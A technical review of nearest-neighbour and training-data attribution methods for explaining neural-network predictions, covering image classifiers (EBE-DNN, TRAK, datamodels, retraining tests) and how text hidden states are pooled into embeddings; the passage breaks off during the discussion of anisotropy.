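# Nearest-Neighbour Explanations for Image, Text and Time-Series Models

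## What is nearest-neighbour attribution, and what would count as success?

Nearest-neighbour attribution explains a single prediction of a neural network by showing the training examples closest to the input in a vector space that a trained network computes. If an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", the explanation is a few training photographs whose internal representations are most similar to that of the new one. The method belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Many other methods in the field score features of the input, such as pixels, words or measurements, by how much they pushed the prediction up or down. The usual argument for showing whole examples is that feature scores are hard to interpret when a feature means little on its own, as a single pixel does.

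According to *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), Rich Caruana and colleagues had already suggested measuring the distance between two cases using the activations of a trained network's last hidden units, so that the explanation would depend on the model as well as the data. A 2025 version, EBE-DNN (example-based explanations from deep neural networks), is about as simple as the method gets.

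### From a classifier to a list of neighbours

A neural network classifier passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below, using parameters set during training, and passes on the results. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The hidden state at a layer is the set of values the network computes there for one input.

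An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes to stand for an input. For an image classifier the obvious choice is the hidden state at some chosen layer, written out as one long vector. The network that produces the embedding, or the part of it that does so, is the encoder. In EBE-DNN the encoder is the lower part of the very classifier that needs explaining. It does not have to be: anyone could embed the same images with an unrelated network, but then the neighbours would carry much less information about the classifier. (Text and time series add a complication, since many networks hold a separate hidden state for each token or time step, and something has to pool these into one vector.)

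To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, EBE-DNN uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1 because they point the same way, even though one is twice as long. The similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The *k* nearest neighbours of an input are the *k* training examples whose embeddings have the highest similarity to the input's.

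### The EBE-DNN algorithm

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step procedure that takes as input a trained network, its labelled training set, a layer number *l* and a number of neighbours *k*.

1. Run every training example through the network and store its hidden state at layer *l*.
2. Run the new input through the same network and take its hidden state at the same layer.
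3. Find the *k* stored embeddings closest to the new one.
4. Take the most common label among those *k* examples as the predicted label.
5. Return that label together with the *k* original training examples, which are the explanation.

Step 4 is a neighbour vote. Suppose *k* = 5 and the neighbours, from nearest to farthest, carry the labels cat, cat, cat, dog, cat. Write each label as a vector with one slot per class, so that cat is (1, 0) and dog is (0, 1). Each neighbour gets a weight of 1/5, and every other training example gets 0. Multiplying weights by labels and adding up gives

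$$\tfrac15(1,0)+\tfrac15(1,0)+\tfrac15(1,0)+\tfrac15(0,1)+\tfrac15(1,0) = (0.8,\ 0.2)$$

which is four fifths cat and one fifth dog, so the vote is for cat. The five weights therefore account for the prediction completely. Nothing else went into it.

But they account for the vote's prediction, and the network made its own prediction separately, through its remaining layers. It may have given cat a probability of 0.99, or it may have answered dog. The idea of weights that reproduce a prediction comes from random forests, where this gap does not exist. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, starts from the fact that a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, computes its output as a weighted sum of training labels. The weights depend on which training examples share a leaf of each tree with the input. This explanation is exact, but it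 can be large. On one task of classifying chemical compounds into two groups, a default forest of 100 trees spread its weight over more than 500 training examples per prediction. Boström reduced this number by changing the model to predict from only the top-weighted examples.

Users of EBE-DNN can apply the same remedy by discarding the network's upper layers and deploying the vote, so the neighbours explain the deployed system exactly. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) went further and introduced networks designed from the start to output a weighted sum over training examples. Anyone who keeps the original network has to show that the vote approximates it well.

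Dong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small images, where the vote could match the network's accuracy if they chose the layer well. They leave to future work whether EBE-DNN is "equally effective in other domains, such as text or time-series data". *Anomaly Detection in Event-triggered Traffic Time Series via Similarity Learning* (2025), a paper on road traffic from the same year, describes example-based attribution for time series as under-explored.

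### Three tests that can come apart

"Effective" could mean several things, as an invented example shows. A network that sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous labels a new photograph poisonous. Its five nearest neighbours are all labelled poisonous, so their vote agrees with the network. All five come from a series of forty pictures that one collector took of a single specimen. If the nearest one is deleted and the network is retrained, the prediction does not change, because thirty-nine almost identical pictures remain. Far down the similarity ranking is a picture of a harmless brown mushroom mislabelled as poisonous, and deleting it lowers the new photograph's poisonous score more than deleting any of the five neighbours does.

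So the nearest neighbour passes a test of agreement with the model but fails a test of causal influence on it. Whether it helps a person is a separate question, and the answer may depend on what that person knows. Someone who knows mushrooms may notice the same ring on both stems and check a field guide, while someone else may notice only that both mushrooms are pale and in wet grass.

The natural measure of agreement with the model is the share of inputs on which the neighbour vote and the network give the same label, whether or not that label is right. Accuracy is a poor substitute because two classifiers that are each right on 90 of 100 inputs can still give different labels on 20 of them, if their mistakes are on different inputs. On those 20, the neighbours would support a label that the network did not predict. Dong and colleagues compare accuracies but give no agreement rate, so it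 is unclear how often this happens.

To claim **influence on the model** is to claim that the network gives its answer *because* these examples were in its training set. This claim is easily confused with the weaker one. Dong and colleagues define example attribution in terms of the "influence of training examples on a model's prediction", yet their algorithm involves no training and none of their experiments changes the training set. A similarity score can show that the network represents two inputs alike, but a different kind of experiment is needed to find out what the network would have done without a particular training example.

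Properly testing whether neighbours are useful to people means giving them a task, such as catching the model's errors or predicting its next answer, and checking whether they do it better when shown the neighbours. An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the reader understand it. Poché and colleagues give the example of two retrieved objects that are both red and round, where the person concludes that colour matters but the model uses shape. An explanation can also convince without informing. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness (the explanation reflects how the model reached its output) from plausibility (users find it convincing). Even a plausible explanation may not be useful, because a row of poisonous mushrooms may raise a user's confidence in the label when the label is wrong.

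### How to measure influence

The direct test of an attribution method is to change the training examples it picks out, retrain the model, and see whether the prediction changes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a typical version. The experimenters choose 100 test examples that the network classifies correctly under five different random seeds (a seed fixes the random elements of training, such as the starting parameters). For each test example, they delete the *k* training examples that the method ranks highest, retrain with three seeds, and check whether the retrained networks misclassify it on average. A better method causes more of these errors with fewer deletions. The experimenters repeat this for six values of *k*, which takes 1,800 training runs.

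Nearest neighbours have a built-in advantage here, because they mostly share the test example's class, and removing any examples of a class tends to weaken the model's prediction of that class. The random baseline in the 2024 experiment therefore also deletes examples from the test example's class. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) lets every method choose only from that class, for much the same reason.

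Deletion can also miss examples that matter. Together, the forty mushroom pictures may well be the reason for the prediction, even if removing any five of them would not change it. When deleting a small *k* of examples leaves a prediction unchanged, this shows only that the network could make it without those particular examples. Relabelling is a stronger intervention because a wrong label teaches the network something false. One experiment in *Datamodels* (2022) used 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Giving each image's most influential training examples a wrong label flipped the prediction with far fewer examples than removing them did, so numbers from the two methods are not comparable.

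Both versions look only at the top of the ranking. The linear datamodelling score, or LDS, tests the scores of all training examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it because looking at the retrieved examples by eye is subjective and unreliable. Let τ<sub>i</sub>(z) be the score that a method gives training example *i* for a test example *z*. Draw *m* random subsets S<sub>1</sub>, …, S<sub>m</sub> of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. Then

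$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

where f(z; θ<sub>S<sub>j</sub></sub>) is the output on *z* of the model trained on subset S<sub>j</sub>, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the gaps. The sum on the right is the method's forecast: add up the scores of whatever examples are in the subset. If the forecasts rank three subsets A, B, C and the retrained models' outputs rank them A, B, C too, the score is 1. If the models put B ahead of A, it falls to 0.5. Averaging over test examples gives the score of the method. Zero means the forecasts are no better than chance.

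An embedding method can enter this test as well. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, describe the usual way: score a training example by the inner product of its embedding with the test example's, and add these scores up over the subset. Their own method replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, in which examples with larger inner products, positive or negative, count for more. (They print the LDS multiplied by 100, so a value of 18 in their results means a correlation of 0.18.)

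The LDS has become the standard yardstick, but two of its properties affect how to read it. One is noise. Training twice on the same subset gives two somewhat different models, and this drags the measured correlation towards zero however good the method is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the effect, for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, as

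$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where *R* is the number of training runs averaged per subset and λ is the ratio of training noise to real variation between subsets. They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, but at only 0.19 and 0.39 for two text models. Putting those figures into the formula with the customary five runs, a perfect method would score about 0.77 on the images and at least 0.96 on the text. With a single run per subset the image ceiling drops to about 0.48. An LDS from an image experiment and one from a text experiment are thus not on the same scale, and a lower number for images need not mean a worse method.

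The other property is that the standard LDS evaluates sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that such scores do not capture all the joint effects of a group of examples. For example, removing one of the forty mushroom pictures would barely change the prediction, but removing all forty could change it completely, and no fixed score per picture can express both effects.

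### Gradient-based attribution

The main alternatives to nearest neighbours try to estimate the effect of retraining without actually retraining. They use the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient g(z) of the loss on an example *z* describes how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. Training on *z* moves the parameters against that gradient. Three measures recur in the literature for a test example *z* and a training example *z′*:

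$$\text{Influence function:}\quad g(z)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z')$$

This estimates, up to a constant factor, how much the loss on *z* would rise if the model were retrained without *z′*. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how sharply moving the parameters in each direction would raise the loss on the other training examples.

$$\text{Gradient dot product:}\quad g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

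This is how much the loss on *z* would fall after one small training step on *z′*, per unit of step size.

$$\text{Gradient cosine:}\quad \cos\big(g(z),\,g(z')\big)$$

The cosine between two examples' gradients measures only whether the examples push the parameters in the same direction, and ignores how hard each one pushes. Hanawa and colleagues found that with the dot product and the influence function, a few training images with enormous gradients repeatedly came up as "relevant", whatever the class of the test image. The cosine avoids this because it cancels the size of the gradients.

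Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the influence function into deep learning. To test it on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, they removed 500 training images one at a time, retrained after each removal, and found that predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also compared influence with pixel similarity in a model that distinguished 1s from 7s. Judged by similarity, every training 7 supports the classification of a test 7, but many 7s harmed it, because the model represented them as very different from the test image and their presence made it less likely to classify that image as a 7. Gradient methods are still not a ground truth. The derivation assumes a loss surface with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have, and Park and colleagues found that influence estimates for such networks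 often scored poorly on the LDS.

A short calculation by Hanawa and colleagues shows how close the two families are. For a linear classifier with input *x*, the gradient cosine splits into two factors:

$$\cos\big(g(z),g(z')\big)=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

Here *r* is the residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector for the label. The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier of this kind, and its input *x* is the embedding from the layer below. So for the parameters of that layer, the gradient cosine is the cosine similarity of the embeddings times a term for the labels. With two classes, the label term is +1 for the same label and −1 for different labels, so the gradient cosine and the nearest-neighbour search rank training examples of the predicted class in the same order. The rankings diverge once the gradient includes the lower layers' parameters. The dot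 product and the influence function also use information that a search by cosine similarity lacks. Both give more weight to examples that the network fitted badly, and the influence function also accounts for how easily the rest of the data could make up for a missing example.

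## How well does it work for image classifiers?

On images, a vote among nearest neighbours can match the accuracy of the network it explains, and nearest neighbours can also do surprisingly well in retraining tests. But the successful votes used embeddings from the classifier's own hidden states, while the best neighbours in the retraining tests came from the embeddings of a separate encoder that shared only its training images with the classifier.

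### Reproducing the prediction

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), the closest predecessor of EBE-DNN, searches every layer of the network, whereas EBE-DNN searches only one. It retrieves the 75 nearest training examples at each layer. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours with a different label, then compares this count with the counts for several hundred held-out images and their correct labels. Suppose a network has three layers, so that an input has 225 neighbours, and 25 of them are not cats. If 30% of the held-out images have 25 or more neighbours whose labels differ from the image's own, "cat" scores 0.3. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and the score indicates how well the training data support that prediction. Replacing the network's own output with this procedure hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST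 (handwritten digits), from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a mistake. A standard classifier labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball", which other researchers had presented as a case of racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the basketball class show seven Black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. This suggested that the ball mattered too. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours became white tennis players on grass. The neighbours supplied a hypothesis here, and it took a change to the input to test it. (They could not have cast doubt on the label itself, because the search covered only the predicted class.)

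Dong and colleagues wanted short explanations, so they used one layer and few neighbours. Their network was ResNet18, which by their count has 20 convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image). They trained it on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and on CIFAR-10, then ran EBE-DNN at each layer with several values of *k*. On MNIST, the neighbours' vote beat the network at every layer but one, whatever the value of *k*. On Fashion-MNIST, it did so at roughly half the layers. They were surprised that the best layers for both datasets were in the middle of the network.

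On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, the choice of layer became critical. At layers 16 and 19, the neighbours' vote was almost as accurate as the network, but it was much less accurate at layer 15, where the neighbours of a car included images from several other classes. Changing *k* mattered far less, and Dong and colleagues settled on 10.

The paper does not explain why adjacent layers differ so much, but the structure of ResNets suggests a possible reason. These networks keep a running representation of the image, and each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to that representation. Going by the paper's numbering, layers 16 and 19 each come first in a block and take the whole running representation as input, whereas layer 15 outputs only a correction. If this is the cause, the running representation after each addition would be a safer embedding.

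The choice of layer also changes what the neighbours seem to have in common with the test image. For a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers retrieve other blue and white pictures. Middle layers retrieve cars with similar hoods and headlights, and the deepest retrieve vehicles in general, some of which look nothing like the test image. Training pushes images of the same class together in the deep layers, so thousands of training cars might all vote "car", and a correct vote is weak evidence that the ten retrieved images are special. Dong and colleagues compared the layers on the test images, so the best layer's accuracy is probably slightly too high.

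### TRAK and datamodels, the methods to beat

Nearest neighbours did poorly in early retraining tests. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, *Datamodels* estimated the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify that test image. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for half the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. With the best of several simpler rankings, including distance in a pretrained embedding, it took more than 600 removals to cause errors on a fifth of the test images.

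A datamodel is a linear model of retraining. The experimenters train a very large number of networks on random subsets *S* of the training set and record each network's margin on the test image *z*, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. They then fit

$$\text{margin}(z;S)\approx b+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

with a penalty that pushes most of the weights θ<sub>i</sub> to zero. The weight θ<sub>i</sub> is the influence score of training image *i*. Since the fit uses actual retraining results, it is hard to beat on accuracy, but the full version for CIFAR-10 took 300,000 networks.

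TRAK, from Park and colleagues, gets by with far fewer. It approximates the trained network by a linear classifier whose inputs are gradients, and applies a standard formula for the effect of deleting one example from such a classifier. With one trained network, the score of training example *i* is

$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

Here φ(z) is the gradient of the network's output on *z*, compressed by a random projection to a few thousand numbers. Φ stacks these vectors for the whole training set, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the network's probability for the correct label of example *i*. So TRAK is also a kind of similarity search, with gradients in place of hidden states. The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian in the influence function, and the last factor gives more weight to examples that the network fits badly. TRAK combines results from several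 networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

### A better embedding for the retraining test

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, revisited the question with a different way of choosing neighbours. Their encoder was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by MoCo, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. MoCo trains the encoder to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings and different pictures dissimilar ones. They also ranked only training images from the test image's class, which worked better than ranking all training images.

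Their third choice was the distance. For each test image they trained an exemplar SVM, a linear classifier with a single positive example, the test image's embedding. The embeddings of all training images in the same class are the negatives. The classifier learns a weight vector *w* and an offset *b*, and the score of a training image with embedding *e<sub>i</sub>* is

$$s_i = w\cdot e_i + b$$

so the images that come closest to the positive side rank highest. Take a seaplane in the airplane class. Nearly every airplane picture has sky in it, so sky does not help to separate this one from the rest and gets little weight. Floats do help, so other planes with floats move up the ranking. Ordinary Euclidean distance would count the sky as well. The exemplar SVM beat it with every encoder they tried.

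Singla and colleagues ran the test on 100 CIFAR-10 test images with a ResNet-9 classifier. For each image, they removed the 1,280 highest-ranked training images and retrained the network five times. If the retrained networks got the image wrong on average, the researchers used binary search to look for a smaller set whose removal had the same effect. They then repeated the experiment, but relabelled the training images with the most likely wrong class instead of removing them. A dash in the table marks a result that they show only as a curve.

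| Ranking | Networks used | Flipped by removing fewer than 500 | Flipped by removing up to 1,280 | Flipped by relabelling fewer than 30 | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo neighbours | 1 | 23% | 55% | 47% | 0.08 |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% | – | 0.15 |
| TRAK | 100 | – | – | 20% | 0.22 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% | – | 0.24 |
| Datamodels | 300,000 | – | – | 50% | 0.56 |

On removal, one encoder beat TRAK built from 20 networks and datamodels built from 10,000, but the full datamodels were clearly better. On relabelling, the encoder almost matched the full datamodels, and it found a smaller set than they did for 32 of the 100 images. A plausible reason for the difference is that relabelling a test image's lookalikes teaches the network that pictures of this kind belong to another class, so finding lookalikes may be most of what a method needs to do. Removal works only if the method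 finds images that the remaining ones cannot replace.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 55%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 1,280 removals can remove about a quarter of the class, and Singla and colleagues did not report the effect of removing that many images at random. Shrinking the class cannot fully explain the result, though, because removing neighbours chosen with a supervised encoder, under the same restriction, flipped fewer predictions. The TRAK baseline may also have been weak. Singla and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.22 for TRAK with 100 networks, while Park and colleagues reported about 0.36 with the same number on the same dataset, though with different training settings.

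The nearest-neighbour method has a poor LDS of 0.08. Singla and colleagues had to adapt it for this test, because it ranks only helpful images, while the LDS also depends on how well a method scores harmful ones. They argue that the LDS matters less for debugging, where the user wants to know what supports a particular prediction. That is reasonable, but it means their result covers only the top of the ranking.

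The test on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, covered 30 images and used a downloaded MoCo encoder. Removing fewer than 16 training images flipped 4 of the 30 predictions, and removing fewer than 130 flipped 16. TRAK required many more removals, but it could be run with at most four networks, which already took 160 GB of storage. Only one network was trained for each removal, so some of the flips may be due to random variation in training.

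### Do these neighbours describe the model or only the data?

The best embeddings came from encoders other than the classifier. Singla and colleagues compared two ResNet-9 encoders, and the one trained with MoCo gave smaller sets than the one trained to classify. Two other self-supervised methods also beat supervised training, but a third, DINO, did not. Encoders trained on ImageNet also did very well, although their architecture, dataset and training objective differed from those of the CIFAR-10 classifier.

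A MoCo embedding does not depend on the classifier, which is a problem for a method meant to explain one. Suppose two classifiers trained on the same pictures label a photograph differently, one as "deer" and the other as "horse". The embedding gives the same ranking of the training images for both. Restricting the search to the predicted class would produce two different lists, but only because the user supplied the two predictions, and neither list could explain why the classifiers disagree. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish data that support an output, which a search can find without using the model, from data that caused it, which only a model-dependent method can find.

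Yet the MoCo neighbours did predict the effects of retraining, so they must capture something about causes, probably because the data determine much of what any reasonable network learns. Singla and colleagues checked this by applying their rankings to another architecture, MobileNetV2. TRAK and datamodel scores computed from ResNet-9 networks became much less accurate on it. The neighbours now beat TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels with 50,000. Only the full datamodels stayed ahead, though they also lost some accuracy.

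Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that the usual retraining test concerns the average behaviour of newly trained networks, because every retraining starts from a new random state. It does not test predictions of how one specific network would have turned out with different data. A description of the data has a decent chance of predicting the average behaviour. It is much less suited to predicting how a specific network would have changed, which is closer to what someone wants to know when a deployed classifier makes a strange prediction.

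Some results favour information from the model. The gradient cosine, computed from a supervised ResNet-9, did worse than MoCo neighbours overall. But it was better at finding predictions that flip after fewer than 200 removals, the cases where a short list of examples is most informative.

Even in the model's own embedding space, the nearest neighbours may not be the training examples that most affect its output. Park and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They removed 400 training pairs chosen for a particular image and caption, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained the model. The similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.11 when they removed the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own space, and by 0.36 when they removed pairs selected using TRAK. In one case the nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear,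 had a negative TRAK score, meaning that it was predicted to weaken the association between the image and its caption.

Visual similarity helps narrow the search for influential training images. The images with the largest datamodel weights look like the test image, whether their effect is helpful or harmful. Similarity therefore doesn't show the direction of the effect, which may be part of why the same-class restriction helps so much.

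### Work from 2025 and 2026

MAGIC, a recent method, fixes every random element of training so that the same data always produce the same network. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate exactly how the loss on a test image responds to a small change in the weight of each training image. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions reached an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods they tested. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because fixing the randomness removes noise that lowers the other LDS scores. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC scored 0.91 after 1% removals and 0.78 after 5%, so its accuracy drops as more data is removed. MAGIC also has to go back through training once for every test image. The 2026 paper's own method, SPELL, approximates the result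 with fewer passes.

Neighbours remain attractive because they are so quick to find, as experiments on image generators show. For each of 110 generated images, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, removed the training images that each method ranked highest, retrained the generator from scratch and measured how much its loss on the generated image rose. When they removed 4,000 of about 100,000 training images, the loss rose by 0.0035 for a random choice, 0.0071 for TRAK, 0.0081 for neighbours from an off-the-shelf DINO encoder, and 0.0107 for the best method. The best method took more than two hours per image, while the DINO search took 12 milliseconds. Relative to the random baseline, the DINO neighbours raised the loss a little under two thirds as much as the best method did.

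With only 500 images removed, TRAK was slightly ahead of DINO. The choice of encoder mattered a lot too: the newer DINOv2 managed only 0.0063 at 4,000 removals, so a more recent encoder is not necessarily a better one for attribution. (Wang and colleagues went on to train an embedding specifically for this purpose.)

Two other papers on image generators report similarly mixed results. *GUDA* (2026) attributes a generated image to groups of training images and uses average CLIP similarity as a baseline. The baseline was sometimes competitive at ranking the groups but typically weaker at identifying the most important one. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* compares small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images. Its method did better than the other methods tested that do not use the generator's parameters or gradients, but its scores are "estimates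 of influence rather than proof of data use".

Even with better similarity scores, a list of neighbours could still be redundant, as with the forty mushroom pictures, and it would not show which part of each image mattered. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a whole set of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without them, which favours varied sets. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction to regions within training images and tests the result by masking those regions and retraining.

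## How is a text turned into a vector whose neighbours mean something?

An image classifier usually takes pictures of one fixed size, so its hidden state at a given layer always has the same number of entries. Texts vary in length, and a language model computes more numbers for longer ones. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and look up a starting vector for each token in a table. In every layer, a step called attention then updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. A text of 12 tokens has 12 hidden states at every layer, and a text of 300 tokens has 300. Measuring the cosine between these two texts first requires pooling, which reduces each text's set of hidden states to a single vector.

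### Last-token and mean pooling

Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of token *i* at the chosen layer, in a text of *n* tokens. The two common choices are

$$e_{\text{last}} = h_n \qquad\qquad e_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Both leave out padding, the dummy tokens that software adds to make texts in a batch equally long.

Last-token pooling suits models such as GPT-2 and Llama, where attention is causal. Each token can use only the tokens before it, so the last token is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole text. (In BERT and its relatives, every token can use every other, and classifiers often use the hidden state of a marker token at the start.) But *Causal2Vec* (2025) points out that the last token's hidden state depends heavily on the words near the end of the text. In a language model without further training, that hidden state also helps predict the next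 token, which doesn't require a summary of everything so far.

Last-token pooling can be nearly useless for finding similar texts. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared it with mean pooling in language models that had no extra training for embedding. One task was to find scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, scored from 0 to 100 by how high the right ones ranked. Mistral-7B scored 42.1 with mean pooling and 0.35 with last-token pooling. Their explanation is that an early word can affect the last hidden state only through connections leading to that one position, but can affect the average through every later position.

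In causal models, mean pooling is biased towards early words, because the first word can influence every hidden state in the average, while the last word can influence only one. Early hidden states also lack information about what follows. In "the bank was steep and muddy", for example, the state for "bank" cannot reflect the word "muddy". One remedy is to feed the text in twice and average over only the second copy. This may give a better embedding, but it changes the input, so the hidden states are no longer the ones that produced the original prediction.

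Last-token pooling does much better when prompting or training leads the model to put a summary of the text in the last token's vector. *ReverseEOL* (2026) prompts the model for a one-word summary of the text, and last-token pooling then beats mean pooling. Fine-tuning for classification has a similar effect. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Llama classifiers with the two kinds of pooling differed by at most 0.015 in F1, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1. Among embedding models, *Text2Token* (2025) works better with last-token pooling, while the older LLM2Vec works better with mean pooling.

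A good default for explaining a classifier is the vector that its final layer takes as input. If that layer uses only the last token, the other tokens' hidden states at the top of the network do not affect the prediction, so averaging them in could produce neighbours that are similar for irrelevant reasons.

A third option, max pooling, takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it preserves signals that are strong in only a few tokens, which averaging dilutes, but it is more sensitive to outliers. In that paper, max pooling was the best of the three at detecting social and governance topics in sentences, while last-token pooling was best for environmental topics.

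### Length, negation and templates

Averaging loses little when a text sticks to one subject and a lot when it doesn't. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, work out how much. Take *k* sentence embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and let *D* be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between pairs of them. The average distance between the pooled vector and the sentences is then

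$$1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{k-1}{k}\,D}$$

For ten unrelated sentences with *D* = 1, the formula gives a distance of 0.68, so the pooled vector has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them. For ten close paraphrases with *D* = 0.05, the cosine is 0.98. A search is therefore likely to miss a long contract that matters because of one unusual clause. The formula assumes that a text's embedding is the plain average of its sentences' embeddings, which is only roughly true. But when Gao and colleagues encoded whole passages from scientific papers, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88.

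A text's length can affect how similar its vector is to others, even when the content stays the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measured the average cosine between comments at each length with three encoders. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT not trained for similarity, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With the embedding models BGE and mpnet, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612 and stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, respectively.

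With DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments also lay closer to the average direction of all comments. In a neighbour search, this could rank long training texts higher regardless of subject, although Liu and Shu measured averages, not neighbour lists. Subtracting the average vector from every embedding did not solve the problem for DeBERTa. Similarity became high for very short and very long comments and low for those in between. Liu and Shu's correction compares only texts of similar length, and a neighbour search could do the same.

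Negation causes the opposite problem, because a tiny change in wording reverses the meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the sentence encoder SONAR gives a cosine of 0.96 for two versions of a long sentence about grant funding that differ in two words but mean the same thing. Inserting "not" into the sentence gives a contradictory pair with a higher cosine, 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that similarity in such models mainly reflects topic, and "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces this to encoders learning a word's meaning from the words around it, since a word and its opposite occur in much the same contexts. A classifier fine-tuned on sentiment has to separate "good" from "not good", so its late hidden states should reflect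 negation better than a general-purpose encoder's.

A shared prompt template can make the mean-pooled vectors of different texts look alike. Suppose a causal model classifies reviews, and each 10-token review follows the same 40-token instruction. Tokens in a causal model attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the instruction's hidden states are identical for every review. Mean pooling then averages 40 constant hidden states with 10 that vary, which makes all the cosine similarities high. Shorter reviews are also pulled closer to the constant than longer ones, which adds another length effect. Averaging over only the review's tokens fixes the problem.

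### Why raw hidden states make poor distances

Even with sensible pooling, raw hidden states often give misleading cosines. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the hidden states of randomly chosen words in different sentences. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. The technical term for this unevenness is anisotropy. (*IsoScore* (2021) disputes the image, because vectors can be very unevenly spread without forming a cone.)

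High cosines alone would not spoil a search. If every cosine went up by 0.5, the nearest neighbours would stay the same. The more serious problem appears when the cosine is split into its parts:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each of the *d* dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five dimensions dominated this sum in the later layers of every transformer they tested. In two late layers of XLNet, a model with 768 dimensions, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. When they dropped one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, cosines computed from the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines, and mostly different pairs now looked similar.

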